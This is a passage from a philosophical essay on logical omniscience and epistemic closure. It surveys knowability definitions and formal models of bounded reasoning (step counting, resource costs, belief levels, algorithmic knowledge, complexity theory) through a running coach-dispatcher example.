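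The dispatcher's knowledge also has consequences of this kind. Suppose the dispatcher knows A ("the river is in flood") from a gauge. It follows by logic alone that either the river is in flood or the gauge is not stuck at "flood". This consequence would be false only if the gauge were stuck at "flood" while the river was normal, and the dispatcher would still believe it then. On Nozick's account, the dispatcher therefore knows A but not this consequence, and thinking about it for longer will not help.

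Nozick saw this as an advantage, because it answers the sceptic who argues that you don't know you have hands unless you know you aren't a handless brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences. Nozick agreed that you don't know you aren't such a brain, but denied that this stops you from knowing you have hands.

Denying that one could know such consequences creates serious problems. It would be very strange for someone to claim to know that they have hands and then admit that, for all they know, they are a handless brain in a vat. The gauge example raises a further problem because the consequence has the form "*p* or *q*". Anyone who denies that the dispatcher could know it has to reject the step from a known *p* to "*p* or *q*", one of the simplest in logic. If they accept that step but deny that one could know a logically equivalent sentence, such as "it is not the case that the river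 is normal and the gauge stuck", they have to reject the replacement of sentences by logical equivalents. Alspector-Kelly says that Dretske and Nozick accepted both principles and that their accounts are therefore inconsistent as written.

A popular alternative requires beliefs to be safe, roughly meaning that you could not easily have held them and been wrong. If disguised mules are rare enough, the visitor's belief that the animal isn't a disguised mule is safe, and closure holds. But the belief would also be safe if the visitor had got it from an astrologer, so it is hard to see what the inference contributes.

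Most philosophers treat closure as the default, and the case against it is weakest for conclusions like F. If the coach were going to be on time, that would probably be because the river was not in flood, and the gauge would show that the river was not in flood. Even philosophers who deny that closure always holds accept it in most cases. So the dispute is mainly about consequences that rule out errors in the agent's own evidence.

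### Small risks add up

A different problem affects conclusions that depend on many premises. Suppose an author knows each of the 1,000 claims in a book, and each has a probability of 99.9% on the author's evidence. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 37%. "Everything in this book is true" follows from what the author knows, but it is probably false. If knowledge requires a high probability, the author could not come to know it by combining the claims.

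Some philosophers, including Williamson, accept that one can know something that is improbable on one's evidence. Others keep closure only for inferences from a single premise, which would exclude both modus ponens, which has two premises, and the dispatcher's derivation of F, which needs more than one sentence from the store. The sensible course is to ask how much risk a given inference involves. If each of the dispatcher's six sentences has a probability of 99%, and they are independent, the probability that all six are true is about 94%, and F is at least that probable. The risk therefore matters much less in the coach example than in the book example.

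A long enough deduction can be risky even if it starts from a single certain premise, because the reasoner may make mistakes. If the chance of a mistake at each step is one in 10,000, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without one is again about 37%. Alspector-Kelly explains that such risks can accumulate until the reasoner no longer counts as knowing the conclusion, even if the reasoning happens to be correct. The argument from joining proofs did not include this risk, because it concerned which proofs exist and not how reliably anyone can follow them.

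A reasoner can reduce the risk of a faulty step by rechecking the proof, preferably with a different method or a different person, but rechecking does not reduce the risk that a premise is false. This is another reason the knowability reading suits mathematics better than everyday knowledge, since mathematicians can derive a great deal from a few axioms they have little reason to doubt.

### Which "could"?

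The objections so far have mostly relied on the idea that an agent could know something only if it is possible for the agent to know it. Heylen and Morales Carbonell compare this definition with three kinds of alternative.

On the simplest definition, something is knowable if someone knows it in some possible situation. This makes some falsehoods knowable. For example, one of the two authors has one sister but might have had two, and could then have known that he had two.

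Dorothy Edgington proposed a counterfactual definition of knowability, on which *p* is knowable if it is possible to know that *p* is actually the case. If the agent had derived T, it might have known that in the real world T is true and the agent does not know it. But it is unclear how someone in a merely possible situation could know anything about the real world in particular. Julian Schlöder's counterfactual definition instead refers to inquiries that nobody has completed. Roughly, *p* is knowable if completing some such inquiry would have taught us that *p* would have been true even if we had not completed it. An agent that had worked out T would know that if it had not done so, T would still have been true but unknown to it.

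Schlöder's definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, which may not match what did happen. Suppose a crying child keeps you from starting to search the kitchen for cookies. If you had finished the search, the most similar situation in which you did not finish might be one where an ice cream van distracted you halfway through. Knowledge about that situation would not be about the real one, in which you never started.

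Michael Fara proposed that *p* is knowable if someone has the capacity to know that *p* is actually the case, meaning that their internal constitution does not rule out knowing it. Fara allows that someone may have a capacity they could never succeed in exercising, so M is no problem for the definition. But nothing in the dispatcher's constitution rules out knowing which road the coach will take, so the definition makes much more knowable than what follows from the store.

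**Dynamic definitions.** Johan van Benthem and others define the knowable as what someone would know after a suitable true announcement. M is not knowable in this sense, because an announcement that lets the agent know T makes M false. Holliday's definition avoids this by requiring only that the agent would know, after the announcement, that M was true before it. Heylen and Morales Carbonell object that the announcements have no source, and suggest replacing them with inquiries. For the knowability reading, the natural replacement is a derivation. The agent could know *p* if, after completing some derivation from what it now knows, it would know that *p* was true when the derivation began.

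Suppose we hold the agent's evidence fixed and allow only reasoning. The definitions then give these answers about whether the agent could know each sentence:

| Definition | M | "W and F", if the dispatcher never derives F | "Theorem 2 is false", for Beth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible knowledge | no | no | no |
| Counterfactual (Edgington) | yes | yes | no |
| Counterfactual (Schlöder) | yes | no | no |
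| Capacity (Fara) | yes | yes | yes |
| Dynamic (Holliday), with derivations in place of announcements | yes | no | no |

The answers for "W and F" are less obvious than those for M. Edgington and Fara require only knowledge that "W and F" is actually the case, which would still have been true if other things had been different. Schlöder's definition would require the dispatcher to know how every detail of the world would otherwise have been. Holliday's would require the dispatcher to derive F in a future where everything is as it actually is, which never actually happens. The last column assumes that Beth has no independent proof from axioms. Only Fara's definition then makes the conclusion knowable for her, because it leaves out the evidence that would lead her to suspend judgement.

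Holliday's definition with derivations seems best for the purpose. It fits the idea of finding something out by reasoning and deals with M, and the defender can set "W and F" aside by leaving out "actually". Beth's case then needs a separate condition, but it would need one under any definition that takes her evidence into account.

In ordinary English, "could" also depends on which facts we hold fixed. David Lewis said that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right sort of larynx and nervous system. But he also said not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he had never learned the language. Kearl and Willard-Kyle apply this to knowledge in *Epistemic cans*. On their view, being in a position to know something just means being able to know it, given whichever facts matter in the context. So whether the first two dispatchers can know F depends on whether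 we hold fixed which inferences they are able to make, and neither answer is correct for every purpose.

Philosophers still disagree about which laws govern being in a position to know. Rossi gives two reasons for this. It is vague how much someone can do to learn something and still count as having been in a position to know it all along, and agents differ in which sentences they can follow and which concepts they have. A logic meant to fit every agent has to fit the least capable one, and then perhaps the only law left is that anyone in a position to know a conjunction is in a position to know each conjunct.

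Some logical consequences are too complicated for any finite reasoner to work out. Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, start from the fact that any sentence *p* is logically equivalent to (*p* → *r*) → *p*, whatever *r* is. One can repeatedly replace *p* inside the longer sentence in the same way, and each result still follows from *p*. However able the agent is, enough replacements will produce a sentence it cannot work out.

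Rossi and Rosenkranz also criticize attempts to set the limits by topic, which run into the same problem seen with Goldbach's conjecture. For example, someone may grasp what it is for a knot to differ from its mirror image and still need advanced mathematics to see that every trefoil knot differs from its own.

### The closure claim that remains

A weaker claim avoids the counterexamples. An agent that knows some premises could come to know a consequence of them by reasoning alone if:

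- there is a finite proof of the consequence from those premises, and the agent has the concepts, rules, memory and time to complete it;
- the premises would stay true, and the agent would go on knowing them, while it reasoned;
- neither the premises nor the conclusion contain "actually" in the philosophers' sense;
- the combined risk of a false premise or a faulty step is low enough for knowledge.

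Anyone who agrees with Dretske or Nozick will also want to exclude conclusions that rule out errors in the agent's own evidence.

The third dispatcher meets these conditions for F. Someone who knew the axioms behind Fermat's Last Theorem in 1950 also meets them, if we grant that person the time and ideas the proof needed, as we did in the first, more generous sense of "could know".

But to tell whether an agent meets the conditions, one has to know not just Cn of what it knows but also what else it believes, how reliable its premises are and how often it makes mistakes. Nor can one apply the claim repeatedly without limit. Each of 100 short derivations may be safe enough to give knowledge if its premises are certain, even though the chain that joins them is too risky. The set of sentences an agent could know in this sense is therefore not closed, even under rules the agent uses well. It is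 closest to closed when the premises are beyond doubt and the reasoner hardly ever makes mistakes. A careful mathematician fits that description much better than a dispatcher who relies on a telephone and a flood gauge.

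## How do models of truncated reasoning work?

Models of truncated reasoning let an agent draw consequences from its store only up to a limit. A careful dispatcher with enough time could work out that the coach will be late, but what the dispatcher tells passengers depends on how far the reasoning has got when they ask. Konolige's deduction model limits which rules an agent has but not how often it can use them. The models described here also limit the amount of reasoning. They differ mainly in what they count, which may be inferences, units of time and memory, or nested assumptions.

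### Easy steps add up

Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that omniscience returns if the limit is that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs in one easy step. The third dispatcher believes A and A → B, and so would believe B. But C follows from B and B → C in one easy step, so the dispatcher would also believe C, then "D or E", and then F. The dispatcher would believe every conclusion the dispatcher's rules can reach, because a chain of easy steps leads to each one.

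But people who never drew easy conclusions could hardly act. Suppose someone sees heavy snow outside and believes that they should wear a winter jacket in heavy snow. They normally put one on, which is hard to explain unless they inferred that they should. Bjerring and Skipper therefore count agents as logically competent if they can immediately answer "yes" when asked about an easy consequence of what they believe. Agents can pass this test without already believing the answer, because the question prompts them to infer it. A model of such agents has to describe how reasoning changes their beliefs, not just what they believe at one moment.

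### Counting steps

Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* starts from a limited version of logical consequence. A set of sentences S *n-entails* a sentence *p* if one can derive *p* from S with at most *n* uses of the agent's rules. With the third dispatcher's rules, the store 1-entails B, 2-entails C, 3-entails "D or E" and 4-entails F.

Unlike logical consequence, *n*-entailment is not transitive, as the earlier example of a three-step limit showed. If the rules are complete and *n* has no upper limit, *n*-entailment is the same as logical consequence.

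Skipper and Bjerring model the agent's beliefs using both possible and impossible worlds. They count any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences as an impossible world. The agent is certain of *p* if *p* is true at every world, possible or impossible, that it has not ruled out. Suppose the dispatcher has not ruled out an impossible world where only the six stored sentences are true. The dispatcher can then be certain of A but not of B.

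In *n* steps of reasoning, the agent can replace an impossible world with one that also contains sentences the first world *n*-entails. Possible worlds stay the same, because they already contain all their consequences. Let Bel(*p*) mean that the agent is certain of *p*, and let ⟨*n*⟩ mean "after some piece of reasoning of at most *n* steps". If the dispatcher is certain of everything in the store, ⟨4⟩Bel(F) is true while Bel(F) is still false. Like Ho's K⁴F, ⟨4⟩Bel(F) can be true even if the dispatcher never takes the four steps.

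Skipper and Bjerring also define an operator [*n*], meaning "after any piece of reasoning of at most *n* steps". Doing nothing counts as reasoning here, so [4]Bel(F) is true only if the dispatcher is already certain of F. The model therefore limits what the dispatcher can infer without specifying which of those inferences the dispatcher will make. Rasmussen, in a forerunner of this approach, agrees with Ho that we cannot expect actual knowledge to obey any nontrivial closure principle.

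The choice of worlds also affects how many steps a conclusion takes. Suppose the dispatcher has derived "D or E" and has two worlds left, one containing D and the other containing E. Modus ponens gives F in both worlds, from D → F in the first and E → F in the second. The dispatcher becomes certain of F in one step, without a rule for reasoning by cases. To represent the second dispatcher, who gets stuck at this point, the modeller must include a world that contains "D or E" but neither D nor E.

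### Charging for each inference

Counting steps treats all inferences as equally hard. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, gives each inference its own cost in time, memory or other resources. Costs belong to particular inferences and not to general rules, so modus ponens can cost more when the sentences are complicated. The agent starts with a certain amount of each resource. If ρ is an inference, ⟨ρ⟩*p* is true when three conditions hold:

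- the agent has enough of every resource to pay for ρ;
- the agent accepts that ρ never leads from truths to a falsehood;
- *p* is true once the agent has performed ρ and paid its cost.

In Solaki's example, Alice sees two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She knows that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The first card shows a vowel, so she can infer by modus ponens that it has an even number on the back. The second shows a 7, so she can infer that it has no vowel on the back. She does this by modus tollens, the step from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*" to "not *p*", which people find harder. Alice has 5 units of time and 4 of memory. Modus ponens takes 1 unit of time and 2 of memory, and modus tollens takes 3 of time and 2 of memory. She has enough for both inferences, with 1 unit of time and no memory left over.

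With only 3 units of time, Alice could make either inference but not both, so what she ended up knowing would depend on which she tried first.

Solaki chose these figures only to show how the model works, but they give an odd result for the dispatcher. If the dispatcher has Alice's resources and modus ponens uses as much time and memory as it does for her, the memory runs out after two inferences. The dispatcher then knows B and C and has 3 units of time left, but cannot go on to "D or E". If reasoning by cases takes 3 units of time and 3 of memory (one for each premise, as in Alice's case), getting from the store to F takes 6 units of time and 9 of memory. Real dispatchers do not use up memory like this, because once they have worked out that the bridge is shut, they can stop thinking about how they got there. Solaki subtracts both memory and time permanently, but permanent subtraction seems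 better suited to resources that do run down, such as time or concentration.

An inference can also remove a world. Suppose one of the dispatcher's impossible worlds contains the six stored sentences and "the bridge is not shut". Applying modus ponens there would produce an explicit contradiction, so the dispatcher stops treating that world as possible. Solaki prefers to limit reasoning by the difficulty of each inference rather than by a fixed number of steps, because experiments can measure difficulty, whereas it is unclear why *n* steps should be manageable and *n* + 1 too many.

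### Counting nested assumptions

Since 2004 Gerhard Lakemeyer, Hector Levesque and others have developed a different measure, the number of nested assumptions an argument needs. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, study a version with numbered *belief levels*. To apply it, one first rewrites the store as "or" sentences, which logicians call clauses:

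- A
- not-A or B
- not-B or C
- not-C or D or E
- not-D or F
- not-E or F

At level 0, the agent may use *unit propagation*. Whenever it has a single letter, or the negation of one, it deletes the opposite from every clause. It has A, so it deletes not-A from the second clause, which leaves B. It then uses B to delete not-B from the third, which leaves C, and uses C to delete not-C from the fourth, which leaves "D or E". This is not a single letter, so the process stops. At level 0, the agent has derived B, C and "D or E", but not F.

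Higher levels allow case splits. A sentence is at level *k* + 1 if and only if, for some letter, the sentence is at level *k* both when one adds the letter to the store and when one adds its negation instead.

F is at level 1, because the dispatcher can split on D:

1. If D is true, it deletes not-D from the fifth clause and leaves F.
2. If D is false, not-D reduces "D or E" to E, and E then deletes not-E from the last clause and leaves F.

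Splitting on F also works. If F is true, there is nothing to prove. If F is false, the last two clauses give not-D and not-E, which contradict "D or E". This is a proof by contradiction. Splitting on A doesn't help the dispatcher, because A is already in the store.

Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which Sally's father is rich and is either Frank or Fred. The conclusion that Frank or Fred is rich is at level 1. Their full language lets an agent split on every possible answer to a question such as "who is Sally's father?", as well as on whether a sentence is true.

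Level 0 is close to what the second dispatcher can do and level 1 to what the third can do, but the match is not exact. Unit propagation treats modus tollens the same as modus ponens, and it does not cover every use of modus ponens. Suppose the store contained the single sentence (D or E) → F in place of the last two. The second dispatcher could then get from "D or E" to F in one step, but in the logic of Klassen and colleagues F would still be at level 1, because neither D nor E is available on its own.

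Chen and colleagues describe level 0 as the agent's explicit beliefs, but it goes well beyond explicit knowledge as defined earlier. It includes B and C before the dispatcher has worked them out, and any weakening of a clause, such as "A or the moon is made of cheese". If the store held a chain of a thousand conditionals starting from A, the consequent of the last one would also be at level 0, although deriving it by modus ponens takes a thousand steps. If a colleague added "the bridge is not shut" to the store, unit propagation would find the contradiction, and every sentence would then be at level 0. Konolige's second dispatcher handled the same contradiction much better.

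A level describes what an agent would believe if it spent a certain amount of effort. Klassen and colleagues leave it to a separate mechanism to decide how much effort a situation deserves. They mention Robert Kowalski's suggestion of an agent that repeatedly takes in information, reasons for a limited time and then acts.

Klassen and colleagues point out that Marcello D'Agostino and his co-authors measure effort in the same way in their depth-bounded logics. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) instead use *depth* to mean the number of layers of "she knows that he knows that…" an agent can follow. F contains no such layers, so in their logic anyone who knows the store knows F at depth 0.

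### How hard it is to stay within a level

Some conclusions need two nested splits. Here is an example from Chen and colleagues, put in terms of coaches:

- If the coach takes the north road and the crossing is open, it is late.
- If the coach takes the north road and the crossing is shut, it is late.
- If the coach does not take the north road and the tunnel is open, it is late.
- If the coach does not take the north road and the tunnel is shut, it is late.

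The coach is late whatever happens. The dispatcher can show this with only two splits by splitting first on the road, then on the crossing if the coach takes the north road and on the tunnel if it does not. Splitting on the tunnel and then on the road fails, because the crossing is still undecided if the coach goes north.

For any fixed level *k*, a procedure can determine whether a sentence is at that level, and its running time is at most proportional to 2ᵏ × *m*ᵏ⁺³, where *m* is the combined length of the store and the question. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The problem is tractable at each level, but the power rises with the level. Doubling *m* multiplies the limit on the running time by 16 at level 1 and by 8,192 at level 10.

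Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is *PSPACE-complete* when the level is part of the input, so that one procedure must handle every level. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. A problem is complete for this class if it belongs to the class and one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for a PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

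This is surprising, because reasoning with no limit appears to be easier. Whether a sentence follows from a store in propositional logic is a *co-NP* problem, which means that every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. For instance, the combination where the coach takes the south road and not the north road is enough to show that D does not follow from the dispatcher's store. A reasoner with no limit can split on every letter and need not choose among them. Finding out whether *k* splits are enough means asking whether there is a first split such that, for each result, there is a second split such that, for each result, there is a third, and so on. Chen and colleagues use this pattern in their proof to translate a standard PSPACE-complete problem into questions about belief levels.

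So belief levels are a practical limit only when they are low. Once the level is at least the number of letters in the store and the question, every consequence is included. For the dispatcher's six letters, that happens at level 6 or earlier. A dispatcher who only wants to know whether the coach will be late can ignore levels and simply reason. It is harder to find out whether a limited number of splits would have been enough.

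Klassen and colleagues prove a similar tractability result for their logic at each fixed level, but require each stored sentence to be a list of alternatives, such as "*p* and *q*, or *r* and *s*". Rewriting a sentence in this form can take exponential time. They expect this to matter little for a store with many short sentences, because one can rewrite each sentence separately.

### Knowledge as what a procedure answers

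Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi took a more general approach in 1994. As Halpern and Pucella present it, the agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows *p* if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes" for *p*. In the original version, the algorithm also takes into account the agent's information at the time.

The definition allows any algorithm at all, including one that always returns "Yes". Halpern and Pucella therefore single out *sound* algorithms, which satisfy two conditions:

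- If the algorithm returns "Yes", the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible.
- If it returns "No", the sentence is false in at least one of those worlds.

A sound algorithm may return "No" for D, since the store does not rule out that the coach takes the south road. This "No" means that the dispatcher does not know D, even in Hintikka's sense, but D may still be true.

The three dispatchers correspond to three sound algorithms. The first looks for the sentence on the dispatcher's sheet and returns "?" if it is not there. The second also tries modus ponens. The third adds reasoning by cases and returns "Yes" for F. A fourth algorithm could check all 64 combinations of truth values for the six letters. It would never return "?" for a question about those letters, and an agent that used it would be omniscient about them.

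The models that count steps or splits can be turned into algorithms of this kind, but their "No" answers need care. Klassen and colleagues suggest using their logic to specify a reasoning service that takes a sentence and a level, and answers "Yes" if the sentence is at that level and "No" otherwise. The service would answer "No" for F at level 0. That answer is unsound by Halpern and Pucella's definition, because F is true in every world compatible with the store, so the service should return "?" instead.

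Rohit Parikh proposed in 1987 that the algorithm could also change the agent's store. Parikh's agent works on a question up to a given limit, then either answers it or says "I don't know", and may keep what it found out along the way. Suppose the third dispatcher can take only one step per question but writes down every answer. If the first question is whether the coach will be late, the dispatcher does not know. But if someone first asks whether the bridge is shut, then whether the coach needs a detour, then whether it will take one road or the other, and then whether it will be late, the dispatcher answers "yes" each time. The questions help only by breaking the reasoning into short enough steps, since they contain no information about the flood or the roads.

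### Limited reasoning with degrees of confidence

Bayesian models describe belief as degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. As Smithies showed, the laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, and at least as much confidence in a consequence as in the sentence it follows from.

Skipper and Bjerring discuss two older attempts to relax these requirements. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that people may treat a contradiction as possible until they know that it is false. This removes omniscience, but a person could then miss any inference, however simple, and still count as rational. In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed applying the requirements only within a small language suited to the problem. The dispatcher's six letters could be such a language. But a truth table in those letters shows that F follows from the store, so a dispatcher who was certain of the store would still have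 to be certain of F.

In Skipper and Bjerring's own model, each of the agent's worlds has a probability, and the agent's confidence in *p* is the total probability of the worlds where *p* is true. When the agent reasons, each world keeps its probability while gaining new sentences. They prove the following result, where Cr(*p*) is the agent's confidence in *p*:

If *p* *n*-entails *q* and Cr(*p*) = *x*, then ⟨*n*⟩(Cr(*q*) ≥ *x*).

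The agent can become at least as confident of *q* as of *p* within *n* steps of reasoning. It can also become certain of any logical truth it can prove in *n* steps.

In the earlier dispatcher example, the six stored sentences are independent and each has a probability of 99%, so the worlds where all six are true have a total probability of about 94%. If none of the dispatcher's worlds contains F or not-F, the dispatcher starts with a confidence of 0 in both. Here, 0 means that the dispatcher has not reached a view, not that the dispatcher thinks both are impossible. After four steps, all the worlds with the six stored sentences can contain F, so confidence in F can rise to at least 94%.

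The model gives a stranger result for a dispatcher who begins by guessing. Suppose worlds with F have half of the probability and worlds with not-F have the other half. Four steps of reasoning can again raise confidence in F to at least 94%, but confidence in not-F stays at 50% because reasoning only adds sentences to worlds. Solaki's model avoids this by removing worlds where an inference produces an explicit contradiction. A probabilistic version would also need a rule for redistributing the probability of the removed worlds.

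Using impossible worlds also means changing the definition of conditional confidence. Bayesians usually define confidence in *p* given *q* as Cr(*p* and *q*) divided by Cr(*q*). But in an impossible world, *p* and *q* may both be true without "*p* and *q*" being true. Skipper and Bjerring therefore divide the total probability of the worlds where *p* and *q* are both true by the total probability of the worlds where *q* is true. Bayes' theorem still holds with this definition.

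### A test for infeasible knowledge

People can know how to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, but not at chess, although the best moves follow from the rules in both games. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, argue that lists and awareness sets cannot explain the difference. These filters determine whether an agent knows something, but don't measure how hard it is to find out. Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for whether agents in a logic know more than they could feasibly prove.

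The test applies to theorems of the form "the agent knows *p*". It compares the length of that theorem with the length of a proof of *p*, and comes in two versions:

- **Weak test:** whenever the logic has such a theorem, *p* has a proof that is at most polynomially longer than the theorem.
- **Strong test:** there is a polynomial-time procedure that constructs a proof of *p* from the theorem.

They use the length of the whole theorem because some statements that someone knows *p* contain more information than others about how to prove *p*. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and writing it down did not help anyone prove it. By contrast, proving the four colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq produced a very long expression with enough information for another computer to check the result.

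Standard epistemic logic almost certainly fails both versions of the test. K*p* is a theorem whenever *p* is a logical truth, and it is only one symbol longer than *p*. The logic would therefore pass the weak test only if every logical truth had a proof not much longer than itself. That would imply that NP = co-NP, where NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. It would pass the strong test only if P = NP, which would make finding such proofs about as easy as checking them. Most researchers expect both equations to be false. An operator meaning "knows after some amount of effort", which Ho also used, does no better, because the amount of effort is unspecified. Artemov and Kuznets could not apply the test to Ho's time-indexed logic, because it leaves too much unspecified about how much effort reasoning takes.

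Their own remedy is to number the knowledge operators. K₁*p* means that the agent can learn *p* in one step, which is true of axioms. For modus ponens, they add up the costs of the premises and count one more step for the inference:

Kₙ(*p* → *q*) → (Kₘ*p* → Kₘ₊ₙ₊₁*q*)

Suppose we treat the dispatcher's six sentences as axioms, together with the long conditional that replaced reasoning by cases, (D or E) → ((D → F) → ((E → F) → F)). B then takes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 steps, C takes 5 and "D or E" takes 7. Three more uses of modus ponens, starting with the long conditional, bring the total to 9, 11 and then 13 for F, so K₁₃F holds. Written out in full, the proof of F has 13 lines, seven axioms and six conclusions.

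In this logic, anything the agent can learn in *n* steps has a proof whose number of lines is at most proportional to *n*. The logic passes the weak test as long as the number *n* adds *n* to the theorem's length, as it would if written as a row of strokes. In decimal notation, the theorem would need only seven digits to refer to a million steps.

K₁₃F guarantees that F has a short proof but doesn't help anyone find it. To pass the strong test, Artemov and Kuznets replace the number with a description of the proof, which records how the steps fit together and which kind of axiom each branch starts from. A computer can rebuild the proof from this description, but an agent that has it already has nearly all of the proof.

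The same comparison suggests that belief levels are a poor measure of proof length. Each split can double the number of cases, so an argument at level 20 may have about a million. The dispatcher needs only level 1, where this problem does not arise.

The table applies each model to the third dispatcher, using the costs assumed above:

| Model | What it limits | Does the dispatcher know F? | What it leaves unlimited |
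| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step counting | Number of inferences | Can become certain of it in 4 steps | Difficulty of each step; skill in choosing steps |
| Rule costs | Time, memory and other resources | Yes, after spending 6 units of time and 9 of memory | Skill in choosing inferences |
| Belief levels | Nested case splits | Yes, from level 1 | Length of chains that need no splits |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Depends on the algorithm | Yes, if the algorithm returns "Yes" | Whatever the algorithm does not limit |
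| Bounded Bayesian model | Number of inferences | Can reach a confidence of at least 94% in 4 steps | Skill in choosing steps; confidence in not-F |
| Numbered knowledge operators | Lines of proof | Yes, from 13 | The search for the proof |

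## What supports truncated reasoning as an account of actual knowledge?

Real people, like the agents in models of truncated reasoning, seem to know some consequences of what they have stored and not others. That alone doesn't show that a limit on reasoning is the right way to describe what they know. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for such a limit from how agents act and deliberate, and psychologists have measured which inferences people make and how long those inferences take.

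### Acting before the reasoning is finished

Ho argues that a theory of agents has to describe the knowledge they can act on. If we assumed that the travelling salesman already knew the shortest tour, or that a chess player with a minute to move knew the winning strategy, we would wrongly predict what they will do.

Agents also know more than what is in the store. If chess players knew only the rules and where the pieces stand, we could not explain why they capture an undefended queen, because a player has to infer that the capture is possible and safe. Designers of artificial agents have mostly chosen to treat agents as omniscient rather than as what Ho calls "complete idiots", hoping that their logic is almost correct about real agents.

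People also rely on limits when they predict one another. Suppose a depot manager knows that a dispatcher settles questions by checking every combination of the six letters. The manager can calculate that an answer will take at most 64 checks without making any of them. Ho points out that one agent can therefore estimate when another will know something without first working out the answer.

Encryption depends on similar estimates, since the sender often relies on an eavesdropper being unable to factor a very large number in time. But an eavesdropper who knew only a list of stored sentences could not read even a message with each letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet. To explain why one code is safe and the other isn't, we have to consider how much reasoning it takes to break each one.

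It is less clear whether the argument from action applies to conclusions that an agent could reach in time but hasn't reached. A salesman who could find the shortest tour in an hour, but spends the hour at lunch, will probably set off on a longer one. If knowledge is what guides action, he doesn't know the shortest tour. We can predict what someone will do from what they could infer by a deadline only if they use the time to infer it. This hardly matters for very easy inferences, because people usually make them as soon as they need them.

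### Thinking without new information

Stalnaker's complaint that an omniscient agent has nothing to compute also applies to thinking in general. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) applies the point to philosophers, who spend much of their time contemplating facts they already know. Aaronson's problem is to find a formal account of knowledge that lets people learn new things by thinking alone. The essay opens with a remark by Alan Turing, who thought that people deny that machines can surprise us because they assume that when a mind is presented with a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it".

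If reasoning takes time, it makes sense for the dispatcher to think about whether the coach will be late, and also to ask whether thinking is worthwhile, since a telephone call to the driver might be quicker. Proofs are useful for a similar reason. Someone who could never have found a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may still be able to follow one, because it breaks a very long inference into steps within the reader's limits. The proof lets the reader reach a conclusion that was previously out of reach, even though it rules out no possible worlds that the axioms left open.

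This argument is effective against the claim that people know every consequence of what they know, but it does much less to show that they know the easy consequences before they think of them. Someone who thinks knowledge is a stored list of sentences can also say that thinking adds sentences to the list and that proofs help people add them. A defence of truncated reasoning in particular also has to explain why people seem to know some consequences as soon as they know the facts, but not others.

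### A measure of easy and hard

In Aaronson's example, people who know that grass is green also know that it isn't pink, but they don't necessarily know the difficult mathematics that follows from other things they know. One objection is that any line between these two kinds of consequence will be arbitrary, which Solaki argued about limits on the number of reasoning steps.

Complexity theory offers a less arbitrary line. Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Long multiplication is efficient in this sense, because it takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers, so numbers ten times as long take about a hundred times as many steps. A truth table grows exponentially, doubling in length with each extra letter, so one for sixty letters would have more than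 a billion billion rows.

This line hardly depends on details such as how one writes the numbers or how a computer organizes its memory. It also avoids the problem that easy steps add up, because an efficient method that uses another efficient method is still efficient. Suppose one method takes at most *n*³ steps and another takes at most *n*². The result of the first can have about *n*³ digits, so applying the second to it can take about *n*⁶ steps, which is slower but still polynomial.

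In 1965 Alan Cobham gave axioms for the functions of whole numbers that one can compute efficiently. In the version Aaronson presents, they run roughly as follows:

- Constant functions are efficiently computable, and so are some basic operations, including addition and multiplication.
- If two functions are efficiently computable, so is the function that gives both results as a pair.
- If two functions are efficiently computable, so is the function that applies one and then the other.
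- One may apply an efficiently computable function over and over, up to a polynomial number of times, provided that it never makes a number longer.

The smallest class of functions that satisfies the axioms is the class computable in polynomial time. An agent can therefore have every ability that follows from these axioms without being able to compute everything. The restriction in the last axiom is essential because squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so thirty squarings turn a ten-digit number into one with about ten billion digits.

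Aaronson proposes that knowing an answer depends partly on having an efficient method for answering questions of that kind. People who have learned long multiplication have such a method for finding products, but nobody knows one for finding the prime factors of large numbers on an ordinary computer. The proposal explains why someone can know how to multiply without knowing how to factorize, even though the two tasks involve the same arithmetical facts.

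The proposal has some serious problems, most of which Aaronson points out. One is that the theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, but any particular question has a fixed size. No efficient method can play perfect chess on boards of every size, but perfect play on the ordinary board would take a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, which strictly counts as efficient. Aaronson replies that growth rates are usually a good guide to what is feasible in practice. But the dispatcher's six sentences are also a problem of fixed size, and a very small one, so the theory cannot explain why the second dispatcher never gets to F.

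A question can also belong to more than one family. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. But anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can tell that it is composite. Whether they know the answer depends on whether they notice this, not on how fast the work grows. Ketland's example of 100 people in 99 houses raises a similar problem. Logicians have proved that inferences of this kind take exponential time for large classes of algorithms, yet people see immediately that at least two of the 100 must share a house.

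Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience in general, but that it gives a good solution for the limiting case where questions grow without bound. I think this solution shows that a distinction between easy and hard reasoning need not be arbitrary. But it doesn't determine where the limit is for any particular person, and it is too generous to describe people, since a dispatcher with a queue of passengers cannot follow a chain of a thousand conditionals that a computer could follow easily.

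### Do more steps make an inference harder?

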